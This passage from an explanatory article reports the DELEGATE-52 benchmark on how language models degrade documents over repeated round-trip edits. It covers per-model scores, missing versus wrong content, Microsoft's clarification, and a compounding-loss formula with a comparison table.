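A program for each domain breaks both versions into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up the remaining 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does.

Each run consisted of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and each round trip started from the output of the previous one. The documents were a few thousand words long, and the prompt included other files on related topics that the model didn't need.

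All 19 models damaged the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with an average score of 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT-5.4 with 71.5%. These three lost about 25% on average, compared with 50% across all the models. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

The 25% is a loss of similarity, so it doesn't mean a quarter of the words were wrong. A single wrong number can do more damage than rewording a whole paragraph without changing its meaning.

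Single round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss. At least one such drop occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Opus's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A few good revisions are therefore weak evidence that the next one won't cause damage.

Laban and colleagues also tried to separate missing content from wrong content in the 38 domains where a document's parts could be meaningfully counted. Missing parts accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The method compares only the number of parts, so if a model dropped one ingredient and invented another, the error would count as wrong content rather than missing content. The difference between the models is probably too large for this limitation to explain fully. If so, damage from stronger models is harder to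 notice because the document keeps its length.

A general model judge would be a poor substitute for the programs. When GPT-5.4 rated how closely pairs of documents of similar length matched in meaning, the correlation between its ratings and the programs' scores was only 0.47. Other generic measures did worse.

#### How far this applies to critiques

The DELEGATE-52 messages are editing instructions rather than critiques, because they don't identify anything wrong with the document. The researchers chose edits that transform much of the document, while most critiques require changes to less of the text. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower on tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on tasks that changed text in place. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that narrow corrections would do less damage.

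The score also combines errors in the requested edit with damage to content that should have stayed the same. For example, if a model files a taxi fare under office supplies and the fare then gets lost, the mistake began in the requested edit. The programs compare only the documents at the start and end of a round trip, so the score doesn't show which of the two edits caused the damage. Some models may also have scored too well, because an incomplete edit is easier to reverse. A model classified 12,409 editing steps and labelled 16.7% of them as carrying out only part of the instruction.

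After the paper attracted attention, the Microsoft researchers published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test in which nobody checks the document between edits. The benchmark isn't meant to measure a model's overall ability, task completion rate or user satisfaction, and the researchers aren't arguing against using AI at work. They put the loss at under 1% for Python and roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, a range that also includes models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

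In the original experiments, four GPT models scored about six points lower on average when they had tools to read and write files and run code than when they did not. In its clarification, Microsoft warns that this set-up was simplified and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, since MR DRE's separate reviser shows how much a different set-up can help, but the clarification gives no measurements of such systems.

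There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models newer than those in the paper. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions were 16 months apart, according to the paper. Today's best models may therefore do considerably better. The slide-editing tests by Kim and colleagues offer a partial check. Systems that used the newer Claude Sonnet 5 left most slides free of other damage, but those tests don't show what happens after many rounds.

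### How damage adds up over rounds

If each round damages a fraction d of the content that is still sound, the share left after n rounds is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

A loss that looks negligible in one revision can remove much of a document over many. If each round loses 2% of the content, 90% is left after five rounds, 82% after ten and 67% after twenty. With a loss of 5% per round, the figures are 77%, 60% and 36%.

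The formula assumes that the rate stays the same and that nothing lost comes back. The DELEGATE-52 results show that the first assumption can be badly wrong. The third column of the table applies each model's loss in the first round trip to all ten round trips.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Ten at the same rate | Actual score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
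| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

All five did better than they would have at a constant rate of loss, because the losses slowed. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip but less than 1% of what remained in the last. Assuming a constant rate leads to larger errors over longer runs. In a separate run of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 79.7% after the first ten. At that rate it would have ended at about 10%, but it scored 58.7%.

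One likely reason is that some documents lose more than others. Suppose half of them lose 10% of their remaining content in every round and the other half lose nothing. On average, 95% of the content is left after one round. If the average kept falling by 5% per round, it would be 60% after ten rounds. It is instead 67%, because the fragile documents lose the most in the early rounds and the others stay intact.

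Repeating tasks also slows the losses. Each document had only five to ten editing tasks, so later rounds repeated some of them. When the researchers used the same task in all ten round trips, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. Losses may therefore slow less than the table suggests for a user who asks for something new each time.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can't replace a long one.

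The rate of damage can also rise as a document grows. In one test, GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% for those of about 10,000. If each critique asks for an addition, the document gets longer, and later revisions may do more damage than early ones.

The assumption that losses are permanent fits DELEGATE-52 better than it fits revision after critiques. DELEGATE-52's instructions never mention the damage, whereas a user who notices a missing paragraph can ask for it back. An agent can also restore content by accident. If each revision permanently removed a quarter of the criteria covered so far, only 42% of the original ones would remain after three revisions. In MR DRE, three of the agents broke between 21% and 33% per revision on average, but their coverage still rose gradually. Some of what they broke must have been only partly lost, or they made up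 for it elsewhere.

A user can't count on such repairs. Content lost in one round may be hard to notice two rounds later, because the previous version lacks it too. Comparing each revision with the last version someone checked in full would still reveal the loss. For the Apollo paragraph, that means keeping the correct five sentences and a list of the changes the user has asked for since, and comparing every later version with both.
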